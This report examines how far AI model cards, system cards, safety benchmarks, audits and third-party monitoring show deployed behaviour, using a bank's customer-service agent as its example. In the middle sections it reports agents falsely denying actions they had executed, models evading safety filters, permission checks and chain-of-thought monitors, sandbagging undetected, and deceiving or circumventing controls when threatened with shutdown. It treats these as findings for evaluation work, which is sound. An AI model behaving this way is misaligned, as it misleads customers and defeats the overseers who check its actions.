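# Trust Signals for AI Systems: What Model Cards, Safety Benchmarks, Audits and Independent Behavioural Data Show About Deployed Behaviour

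## What a trust signal has to establish

A trust signal is any published document, score, certificate or record that someone offers as a reason to rely on an AI system. Readers usually want to know about deployed behaviour, meaning what the system does after release with real users, data and tools. Most signals describe something else, such as a test before release or a company's procedures, so readers have to infer deployed behaviour from them.

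Suppose a retail bank is about to give an AI agent access to its customers' accounts. An agent is an AI system that acts through software tools over several steps, so this one can refund a fee, block a card or send a transfer as well as answer questions. The bank is the operator, the company that deploys the agent and sets its instructions and permissions. A different company, the developer, trained the model inside the agent. The bank's risk officer has four pieces of evidence to read before approving the agent.

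The developer has published a system card, a document that describes the product, its intended uses, the tests the developer ran and the limits it found. A model card covers only the model. The developer knows the system better than anyone, but it also earns money if the bank approves the system.

The model has a score on a safety benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, meant to measure unwanted behaviour or dangerous ability. The score is usually the share of cases the model passed. The developer or an outsider can run the test, so the bank has to check who did.

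An audit certificate comes from an assessor who was not responsible for building or running the system. The assessor checked the system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria at a given time and found that it met them. The certificate's value depends on the criteria and on what the company let the assessor see.

Finally, an organisation other than the agent's developer or operator publishes a score for the agent. It computes the score from its own repeated tests or from records of the agent's past work, and the score may change from week to week. The developer or operator may still be paying the organisation.

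All of this evidence could be accurate and the agent could still mishandle the accounts.

### From the signal to the deployed system

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the argument-based account of validity to machine learning. On this account, validity belongs to an inference that someone draws from a score, under conditions they have to state, and not to the score itself. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about deployed systems, using automated driving as its example, and argues that the useful question is which claim a measurement supports and under what conditions.

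The bank's claim is roughly "this agent will rarely break our rules when it handles our customers' accounts". To infer this from any of the signals, the bank has to assume that it is running the model version that was evaluated, with the same instructions and tools, on similar inputs; that the model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested; that the grading was correct; and that the publisher reported everything relevant.

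If the version differs, the signal describes some other system. This happens easily with hosted models, because the provider can change the weights, hidden instructions, safety filters or hardware without changing the public model name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, note that an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed it within four days, and users saw the same model name throughout. They also sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months in 2026 and collected 69,600 of the identifiers that OpenAI attaches to responses to mark the configuration behind them. Every name returned more than one identifier. Even the most stable, a dated snapshot that users treat as fixed, returned 37, and the most common of these covered only 18.8% of responses. OpenAI does not document exactly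 what the identifier covers, so the finding does not prove that behaviour changed, but it does mean that the bank cannot use the identifier to confirm that it has the model somebody else tested. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that operators manage model updates as they would any other software dependency, since a provider's own tests cannot anticipate what each application needs.

Instructions and tools reach the model through the harness, the software that controls what the model sees, which tools it can call and whether anything checks its actions. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, therefore treats the model, harness and environment together as the system being tested. If the bank's harness differs from the tester's, the score may not apply to the bank's system. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, ran four open-weight models in a simulated retail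 bank, each in five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 episodes. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second copy of itself reviewed every action, but 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of being given the manual. That 11.5-point drop moved it from first to last among the four models. Another model's results barely changed, and the difference in harness effects between models was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

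*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) provides evidence on the other side, finding that two of three harnesses shifted measured safety by less than two percentage points on average. But the averages hid large differences. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the third harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A bank that will run one model in one harness should probably give little weight to these averages.

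Test inputs that differ from those in real use can make a weak agent look strong. Huyut's first pilot used a short manual and told the agents how many days had passed since a customer signed a loan. Agents handled at least 97.3% of cases correctly in every harness. Huyut then lengthened the manual, gave calendar dates as real customers would, and had the customer push back. In the main study, agents got 67% to 71% of the loan-withdrawal cases right, mostly because they miscounted the days.

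Public benchmarks may be even less like ordinary use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Kaur notes that the queries came from ordinary users, so the prompts might still be close to real attacks. A gap between test prompts and ordinary use matters because a perfect test result puts no limit on the failure rate in use if failures cluster in a kind of request that customers make all the time but the test rarely includes.

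A model may also behave well only when it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proves that an average score cannot reveal this.

Grading means deciding whether an output counts as a failure, and the grader may be a person, a program or another model. A poor grader can mistake a failure for a success. In about 26% of the episodes where Huyut's agents broke a rule, the agent told the customer it had not taken an action that it had just executed. Typically, the agent cancelled a loan after the 14-day window had closed, then told the customer it could not cancel because the window had closed. Anyone grading only the conversation would have marked this as a correct refusal, but the log of executed actions showed the cancellation. The 26% figure is approximate because it comes from an exploratory analysis with two AI judges. The customer's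 scripted reply may also have prompted the denial. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) also recommends checking logs, based on a wider review of agent tests.

Readers cannot weigh even a sound test if its results are reported incompletely. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate of 0%, without a denominator or a rounding rule, does not establish that there were zero failures. Four failures in 1,000 also round to 0%. Selective publication does more damage, because a developer that runs ten tests and publishes only the best three can mislead readers even if it reports each of the three accurately.

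Findings that are each correct can still fail to support a conclusion when combined. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives a legal example with invented figures. A model answers 90% of benchmark questions correctly when the test supplies the legal texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a research tool. Suppose the tool also overlooks a controlling case in 20% of requests. The drafts do not reveal the omission, and the lawyers do not run a new search. A fifth of the finished memos are then defective, even though both percentages are still correct. Reynolds asks that the studies being combined match in the system evaluated, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period, or that someone supply evidence to account for any difference. Even a full match can be insufficient, for instance if reviewers miss more of the errors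 that stronger models make. In the bank's case, the developer has the test results while the bank has the harness and the customers, so neither can check the whole chain of inference alone.

### Who produces the signal, and when

People often merge two questions about a signal: who produces it, and whether they produce it once or continuously. The answers vary separately.

| | Once, or at long intervals | Continuously |
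|---|---|---|
| Developer | A system card that the developer writes at release | The developer's monitoring of its own production logs (records of real use) |
| Third party | An outside audit | Outside tests that query the live system every day |

Independence guards against the producer's conflict of interest, but it can limit access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that a company's own statements benefit from inside access but come with a conflict of interest, while outsiders may be free of the conflict but often lack the access. Continuity matters because systems change. They warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to combine periodic deep assessments with automated monitoring of whatever changes fast.

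Neither property makes up for the lack of the other. An outside audit of GPT-4o that ended in March 2025 would have been independent, but for several days in April it would have described a model that OpenAI was no longer serving. OpenAI's own production logs covered those days, but outsiders had to rely on the company to disclose what was in them. Continuous measurement by outsiders has both properties in principle, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that third parties leave most hosted models largely unmonitored for changes. When third parties do send test prompts to a live system, they learn about its current version but don't see what it does with the bank's customers.

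### The six steps from behaviour to score

The word "independent" is also too coarse to describe how a score is produced, because different people may control different parts of the work. The scoring pipeline has six steps, and Huyut's study has a clear example of each.

1. Choose what to measure. Huyut counted forbidden actions and wrongful refusals separately. A count of forbidden actions alone would have given full marks to an agent that refused everything.
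2. Choose the inputs. The study used 156 cases in 11 families of rules, with both permitted and forbidden requests.
3. Record. The simulation kept every executed tool call as well as the messages.
4. Grade. A fixed program applied the rules to that record, with no AI model in the loop.
5. Aggregate. Averaged over the four models, the best and worst harness differed by 4.8 points, which would have hidden the gap of 11.5 points for one of them.
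6. Publish. Huyut released the traces of all the episodes, so others can recompute the figures.

Whoever controls one of these steps can change the score without changing the agent. An outside laboratory might grade correctly but on cases the developer picked, or it might report an unflattering result that the developer then declines to publish.

Across the whole pipeline, it also matters who pays for the work and who appoints the people who do it. These can be different parties, as when a developer pays a fee and a regulator picks the assessor. Brundage and colleagues observe that when developers do give assessors non-public access, they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Their proposed remedies include disclosure of financial ties and standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor.

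### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose the bank tests its own agent, in its own harness, on a random sample of real requests, and sees no failures. What it can conclude still depends on the number of trials.

Let p be the true failure rate. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%, so

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

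For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero in samples of more than 30 patients.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the test cannot rule out, at a million interactions |
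|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 10 |

The true number of failures may be zero in every row. But after 1,000 clean trials, the bank cannot rule out 3,000 failures a day. It needs about 300,000 clean trials to lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 1 in 100,000.

Small tests can still provide evidence against high failure rates. Kaur gives the example of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time, so a perfect score is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. But a model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would pass them all 94.9% of the time, so a perfect score is almost no evidence against a failure rate that low.

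The rule assumes independent trials from real use, and much testing meets neither condition. Test writers often write many variants of one prompt, which tend to pass or fail together. As a rough correction, Kaur divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of variants per prompt and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 trials count as about 294 and the bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%. Grading errors also raise the bound. If the grader misses a quarter of all failures, 1,000 independent trials with no recorded failures bound the true rate at 0.4%. If the trials come from a benchmark instead of real use, the bound applies to requests like those in the benchmark. Applying it to the bank's customers requires separate evidence that their requests are similar.

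Testers usually find failures during a long test campaign, and the developer fixes them as testing continues. The important quantity is then the chance that the next input will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen before. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses that chance to decide when a system is safe to release. It, too, assumes that inputs are independent.

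Production supplies large samples quickly. A system that handles a million interactions a day produces 300,000 in a little over seven hours, all from real use. Someone still has to grade them correctly, and by then any failures among them have already reached customers.

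## What developers disclose in model cards and system cards

The developer knows more about its system than any other source in the risk officer's file, but it also decides what the system card leaves out. Much of the research on cards consists of counting these omissions.

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every trained model come with a model card, a short document giving its intended uses, the data its makers had tested it on and any differences in accuracy between groups of people. One of their examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs. The model is more or less the whole product in that case, so describing the model was enough. A chatbot also depends on hidden instructions, filters and monitoring, so developers began to write system cards. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023.

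Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic announced in September 2026, show why the difference between a model card and a system card matters. They have identical weights, but Fable blocks some biology and cybersecurity requests that Mythos will answer for vetted customers. A description of the weights alone would fit both products. Companies still mix up the terms "model card" and "system card". The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a correction from the first term to the second.

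### A system card from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, and most of them describe tests.

| Part | Pages | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic's rules for catastrophic risks) | 31 | Help with biological or chemical weapons; automation of AI research; overall alignment risk |
| Cyber | 14 | Finding and exploiting software flaws; strength of the safeguards |
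| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, self-harm, political bias |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Malicious use of agents; hostile instructions hidden in what an agent reads |
| Alignment | 49 | Misleading users, exploiting flaws in training tasks, evading safeguards |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's apparent preferences and feelings |
| Capabilities | 40 | Coding, mathematics, professional work, healthcare |

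Anthropic calls these pre-deployment evaluations and ran most of them in-house, with some help from outside testers. The card was published with the release, so it could not cover how the two products then behaved in public use. It does include results from use inside the company. Through monitoring, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started further agents with permission checks switched off. All of this behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (single model outputs) that Anthropic monitored.

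For the bank, this may be the most relevant number in the card's summary, because an agent that overstates what a customer has authorised could move money. But it is hard to convert into a failure rate for the bank, because an agent may produce dozens of completions in one task. At 50 completions a task, a rate just under 0.01% could affect almost 0.5% of tasks, if each case falls in a different task. AI company staff also ask for different things than bank customers do, and the figure includes only the cases the monitor caught. In the same summary, Anthropic ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

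OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, includes Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations that OpenAI assembled using production data. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, which makes the tests good for comparing models, but it warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. It also ran the tests without the additional safeguards that protect the product, so the scores describe the model more than the system. In a separate simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The bank can learn from this ratio which model did better, but it also needs to know how often each one failed.

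OpenAI also monitors for misalignment in all external use of Astra that involves tools, and it has committed to keep tracking the benchmark categories after launch. So OpenAI now continuously collects its own evidence about deployed behaviour, which is the kind of evidence the bank would like to see. It says it plans to share more about its monitoring practices, but it will decide how much to share and when.

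Developers revise cards after release. By 29 September the Astra card had six entries in its change log: two clarifications, a correction to health-test scores that a misconfiguration had distorted, a note about updated alignment tests, and two appendices on newer products. The health-test correction came 19 days after publication. Anthropic made a round of corrections to its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within two days of release. Developers deserve some credit for correcting mistakes publicly, but an operator using the release-day version of either card would be relying on figures or descriptions that the developer has since withdrawn.

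### What researchers have counted

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count, which covers published test results. It merges results from leaderboards, testing software and community contributions into one database of 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Its software shows readers what information is missing for each result.

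The researchers first checked whether results included the settings someone else would need to rerun the test. For an ordinary benchmark, they required only the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) the model may produce. For tests of agents, they required more, including the plan and limits of the run. Of the 50,461 entries, each a combination of model, benchmark and metric, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one required setting. The token limit was missing from 95.6% of entries and the temperature from 93.9%. Even an entry with both settings might be hard to reproduce, since the check leaves out things like the hardware and the random seed.

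Developers did worse than third parties on this measure. The database has both a developer's report and a third party's report on the same model and benchmark in 180 cases. On average, the developers' reports filled 0.0% of the basic fields and the third parties' reports filled 16.6%. Part of the gap could come from how reports reached the database. It has converters for three standard testing packages, whose logs can include the test settings. A score copied from a leaderboard may lack those settings, even if the developer gave the temperature in a footnote. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that a field can be empty because nobody captured the information. The 0.0% is best read as describing the merged record, and developers may have disclosed somewhat more elsewhere.

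Their figure for benchmark documentation should be treated with more caution. The median benchmark was 10.7% complete, or three of the 28 fields they looked for. But most of those fields evidently come from a catalogue that had matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a catalogue description were 93% complete and the others 11%. The median benchmark has no description, so the 10.7% probably reflects how many benchmarks the catalogue has covered so far more than how well benchmark authors document their work.

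Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so a reader can almost never check one organisation's result against another's. That party is often someone other than the developer. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, 383 of 401 models had only third-party results and six had only developer results. Developer-only reporting was rarest on safety benchmarks, at 0.8%, and most common on agent benchmarks, at 15.1%. Agent benchmarks are the tests closest to what the bank wants to deploy.

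Where more than one organisation had scored the same model on the same metric, the researchers grouped those scores and flagged the group if the highest and lowest differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, or five points on a scale from 0 to 100. They flagged 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). Among all pairs with more than one reporter, of which there are about 900, the flagged share was only 7.2%, presumably because most of those pairs have no metric that two organisations both scored. Anyone who quotes the 51.9% should also say that it covers only 181 groups.

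Scores can differ without anyone being dishonest, so neither percentage measures dishonesty. Three organisations reported GPT-5 scores from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and Reuel and colleagues think differences in test setup are the likely reason. For Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Neither made the model, and they may have tested different sizes of it, since Meta released several. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance, and two runs with identical settings could differ by more than 5% on a small benchmark.

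All of these results come from tests, so the database cannot show how much developers disclose about use. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, looked at documentation more broadly. They wrote a weighted list of things a developer ought to disclose, searched public sources for each item, and had three language models label the evidence as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, with the majority vote deciding the label. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3, cheap enough to repeat every week. However, the three models can agree on a wrong label, and if the search misses a disclosure, the item can be wrongly marked absent.

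Some frontier developers, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The 50 models lost the most points on deceptive behaviour, 148 of a possible 200 (four per model). They also lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (confident false statements) and 116 of 200 on child safety. Mamirov and colleagues also read 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, but only about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

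Almost half of the marks in this scheme are for safety evaluations and critical risks, and none are for behaviour after release, so a developer could get full marks without disclosing anything about what its system does in use.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment led from Stanford, scores companies partly on what they disclose about how their models are used. Its third edition gave 13 companies a score out of 100 for their main models. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports and the researchers prepared the other six. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators on usage data and monitoring, and found that companies were most opaque about their training data, their computing resources, and the use and impact of their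 models after deployment. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

That fall overstates how much companies changed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that this was the first edition to revise the original indicators. The list of companies also changed, and two of the four newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, scored 14 each, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Without those two, the average would have been about 45, so they account for roughly a quarter of the drop. The new list cannot explain Meta's fall from 60 to 31, because Meta was in both editions, but the stricter indicators might explain part of it.

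xAI's results show how much depends on the choice of items. It was among the leaders in the Atlas and joint last in the Index, and the two studies came out in the same month. They may have covered different xAI models, but they also asked different questions. The Atlas rewards a developer for describing safety tests, whereas the Index also gives credit for disclosing data sources, usage and economic impact. Before the bank takes comfort from a transparency score, it should check whether any of the points were for the things it wants to know.

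### When silence is bad news

The gaps may matter less than they seem to, because a reader can draw conclusions from what developers leave out. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981 about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods.

Suppose the quality of AI systems is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer can publish a proven score or stay silent, and banks pay for the quality they expect. If every developer stays silent, banks expect 50, so any developer above 50 gains by publishing. The developers who remain silent then average 25, and those above 25 gain by publishing. This lowers the silent group's average to 12.5, and the process repeats until only the worst developer has nothing to gain. Banks can then assume that a silent developer has the lowest quality, and developers disclose their scores without a law requiring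 it.

The argument needs disclosures that readers can verify, since otherwise every developer would claim 100. It also needs readers who notice omissions, and disclosure has to be cheap. The last two can go into the example. Let c be the cost of disclosure, in points, and let λ be the share of readers who notice an omission and reason as above. The other readers assume that a silent developer is average. If all developers below some quality q stay silent, their average is q/2. A developer at exactly q is indifferent between publishing and silence when

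q − c = λ(q/2) + (1 − λ)50, which gives q = (100(1 − λ) + 2c) / (2 − λ).

When every reader notices (λ = 1) and disclosure doesn't reduce a developer's payoff (c = 0), q is 0 and every developer discloses. If disclosure reduces the payoff by 10 points, q rises to 20. If only half of the readers also notice, every developer with a quality below about 47 stays silent. A careful bank should then expect a quality of about 23 from a silent developer. Silence still suggests low quality, but the developer could as easily be mediocre as terrible.

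Verification is weak in practice. Reuel and colleagues' database has both a developer's report and an outsider's for only 180 of its 49,865 pairs, or less than 0.4%, and it seldom includes the settings needed to rerun a test. Someone with access to the model could still run a similar test, but nobody outside Anthropic can do that for the 0.01% figure from its internal monitoring, because the logs are private.

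Readers also have trouble noticing what is missing from a card, because cards have no standard layout. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the cards they studied, with information about usage under 97 different labels. Changes in wording are even harder to spot. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, noted that Anthropic's card for that model described a new threshold for biological and chemical risk as a clarification. The company called the same change a revision in its own policy document, and Mowshowitz argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach. Few risk officers would catch this, because doing so required comparing two long documents and already knowing the old threshold.

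Mamirov and colleagues point out that thorough documentation takes dedicated staff and can reveal training methods or data sources to competitors. That would explain much of the secrecy about training data, but not a missing temperature setting, which is a single number that reveals almost nothing. Third parties, who had no product to protect, also left most of the basic fields empty, and they don't seem to have been hiding bad news. More likely, few readers ask for the settings, or the database failed to pick them up. A bank that treated every such blank as a warning would be wrong most of the time.

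Stanford University (2025) reports that developers in the Index fall into three clusters, at about 75, 35 and 15 points, whereas the 1981 argument predicts that they would converge on full disclosure. Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, and less on industry-wide incentives. Legal pressure may help a little. Exame reports that companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tend to score slightly higher, although the more open companies may have been readier to sign.

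The conditions look least likely to hold for behaviour after release. Outsiders can't verify figures from private logs, and cards have no customary section on the subject whose absence readers would notice. Disclosure can also hurt the developer, because journalists can report a published failure rate and competitors can use it to win sales. Grossman and Milgrom also assume that buyers know the seller has the information, but a developer that says nothing about failures in use may never have measured them. So the bank should infer very little from a card's silence on the subject. It will learn more by asking whether the developer measures the failure in question, on what share of traffic, and with what result. A refusal to answer a specific question is much closer to the silence Grossman and Milgrom had in mind.

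### Admissions against interest

Cards are still useful because they can report on work that outsiders rarely have the access to do. For the card on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic reviewed training data, examined the model's internal workings and tested a version without safeguards.

Cards are also more believable when they report something unfavourable about the product. Developers would like to report that their model is safe whether or not it is, so this claim does little to distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. Reporting that a model has become worse in some respect does not help sell it, so when a developer does report this, the most likely reason is that it found the problem.

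OpenAI makes an admission of this kind in the Astra card, which states that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. Astra is better at controlling that text and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The day after OpenAI published the card, Gonzales (2026) wrote in *GPT-6 Astra*, on the trade site eWeek, that these safety disclosures mattered more than the model's gains in intelligence.

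Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, described the alignment risk from Fable 5 as very low. In its September card, the company rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low. It also reports a decline in honesty, with Mythos 5.1 complying more often than other recent Claude models when instructed to say something it knows is untrue, at least when it expects little harm. This might matter more to a bank than the catastrophic risk, since a badly written instruction could lead such a model to mislead customers about a fee.

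There are reasons to discount both admissions somewhat. Anthropic attributes its new rating to uncertainty after recent incident disclosures, so part of the bad news was already public and confirming it did the company less harm. An admission can also make the claims around it more credible, and OpenAI's appears in a list that also describes Astra as better aligned and more robust than its predecessor. The size of the problem is uncertain. OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall. A reader could reasonably believe OpenAI about the direction of the change and still be unsure how often it would matter in a bank.

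The admission is still useful to the bank. OpenAI describes its monitoring of external use as an additional layer of protection after release, and it parallels an internal system that reads the model's reasoning. If that reasoning has become less revealing, the bank should rely less on OpenAI's monitoring and more on its own log of executed actions, which will show a transfer whatever the model wrote beforehand.

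## Safety benchmarks run before release

Most results in a system card come from tests, many of which are safety benchmarks. A recent benchmark for agents shows how the scoring pipeline works.

### One benchmark from cases to score

*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an agent takes a harmful action rather than fail at its goal, when nobody has asked it to do harm. The design draws on the fraud triangle, a theory in criminology that people commit fraud when they are under pressure, have an opportunity, and can justify the act to themselves.

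The researchers wrote 35 cases, one for each combination of seven industries and five threats to the agent. The threats are shutdown, a change to its goals, and the loss of better reasoning, of tools, or of resources such as data. Each case gives the agent an office job, an inbox and two or three easy tasks. While reading its messages, the agent comes across the threat and an opportunity to misbehave, for example by deceiving a colleague or getting around a control. The researchers never state the threat or the opportunity outright, because an obvious dilemma would look like a test.

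The benchmark runs on Inspect, open-source testing software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The tools are simulated, so no email reaches a real person. The test covered ten models.

The grader is GPT-5 mini, which reads each finished run and applies a rubric specific to that case. To check it, a human expert graded 105 runs without seeing its verdicts. The researchers report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

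κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of runs on which the two graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.79. If both graders flagged about a quarter of the runs, roughly the average rate in the study, then pₑ is 0.625 and pₒ is about 0.92, so they disagreed on about eight of the 105 runs. The grader model often misclassified neutral phrases as malicious, which would push scores up. OpenAI makes the grader and four of the ten models tested, so it would be useful to check whether the grader favours OpenAI's models.

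Each model ran each of the 35 cases 25 times, for a total of 875 runs, and its score is the share of runs with misaligned behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62.1%, GPT-5.5 4.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.2%. These differences are far too large for grading errors to explain, so the benchmark is useful for comparing models. But repeated runs of 35 cases contain much less information than 875 separate cases would. If the correlation between repeats is 0.5, the 875 runs are equivalent to about 67 independent trials under Kish's design effect, the usual adjustment for correlated trials.

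The score also applies only to a situation that the bank's agent may rarely meet. Suppose one in 10,000 of the bank's tasks involves both a threat and an opportunity. At a 62.1% failure rate in those tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro would fail about six times in 100,000 tasks. When the researchers removed both the threat and the opportunity, the same model still misbehaved in 0.3% of runs, which would mean about 300 failures in 100,000 ordinary tasks. The 0.3% should therefore matter more to the bank, but it rests on a handful of flagged runs, and the grader's tendency to misread neutral phrases could account for all of them.

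### A different grader

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, shows how much the choice of grader can matter. It gave agents 356 tasks with real tools, such as a web browser and a command line, in a sealed environment, and graded each run twice. A script checked whether the agent had caused specific damage, such as a deleted file, and GPT-4.1 read the agent's reasoning and actions to look for unsafe attempts as well.

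| Model | Unsafe according to GPT-4.1 | Unsafe according to the script |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 51.2% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.2% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.8% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 32.6% |
| o3-mini | 72.7% | 32.3% |

o3-mini is the least safe of the seven models according to GPT-4.1 and the safest according to the script, although its margin there is tiny. GPT-5 is the worst according to the script. One likely reason is that the script cannot see an attempt that failed, so a model that tries to do harm but is bad at finishing tasks looks safe. A bank would want to know about those attempts, because the next version of the model may succeed.

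GPT-4.1 also missed many unsafe runs. Two human experts graded a random sample of 100 runs by GPT-4o, agreeing with each other 94% of the time. They rated 71.7% of the runs unsafe, while GPT-4.1 rated only 35.9% unsafe. It tended to overlook agents that carried out a harmful request without first agreeing to it. It also labelled many runs as failures to reach the risky part of the task when the agent had reached it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore treat their published rates as lower bounds. Some newer graders may do better, as GPT-5 mini's agreement with a human in *AM-Bench* suggests, but readers still need to see a check against humans on the benchmark in question.

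### A different harness

Harness effects can be accidental. The harness that produced the large sycophancy swings in *Safety Under Scaffolding* splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model, and has a final copy combine the answers. When it split multiple-choice questions, it usually dropped the answer options, so the copies answered a different kind of question. Measured safety fell by 7.3 points on average across four benchmarks. In a separate experiment, the same sycophancy questions scored 19.6 points higher in open-ended form than in multiple-choice form. The two forms also had different graders, so the 19.6-point difference comes from a change in procedure and may not reflect any change in the model.

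Other harness effects are deliberate. OpenAI tested its agents on adversarial office tasks with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests without the policy and 7.4% with it. For GPT-6 Astra, the policy reduced the rate from 6.8% to 4.3%. Users get the policy by default, but a bank that writes its own instructions might leave it out.

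ARC-AGI-3 tests capability rather than safety, using unfamiliar interactive puzzles, but it shows how large a harness effect can get. Changing the harness, with no change to the model, raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37.2 points. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard, provider-neutral harness. On the same day, it scored 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's own context management, the software that controls what information remains available to the model during a long task.

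ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the score for comparing models, but an operator who plans to run Astra with OpenAI's context management may learn more from the 99.9%. Both scores are correct, but a ranking becomes misleading if only one developer's model gets a harness built around its strengths.

### The gap as a sum

Every difference between the test and real use is an assumption that can fail. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, write the total effect as a sum. Let R_B(f) be the performance of model f on the benchmark and R_D(f) its performance in deployment. Then

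R_D(f) − R_B(f) ≈ Σ Γ_a

where Γ_a is the change in performance that comes from the failure of assumption a.

Raman and colleagues use the example of a randomised trial that Bean and colleagues published in 2026, in which members of the public used chatbots to work out what was wrong with a patient. The models named the right condition 95% of the time when given complete case descriptions written by doctors. Raman and colleagues then relaxed the benchmark's assumptions one by one.

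| Condition | Correct | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write the question, one message | 95% | |
| Patients write the question, one message | 83% | −12 points |
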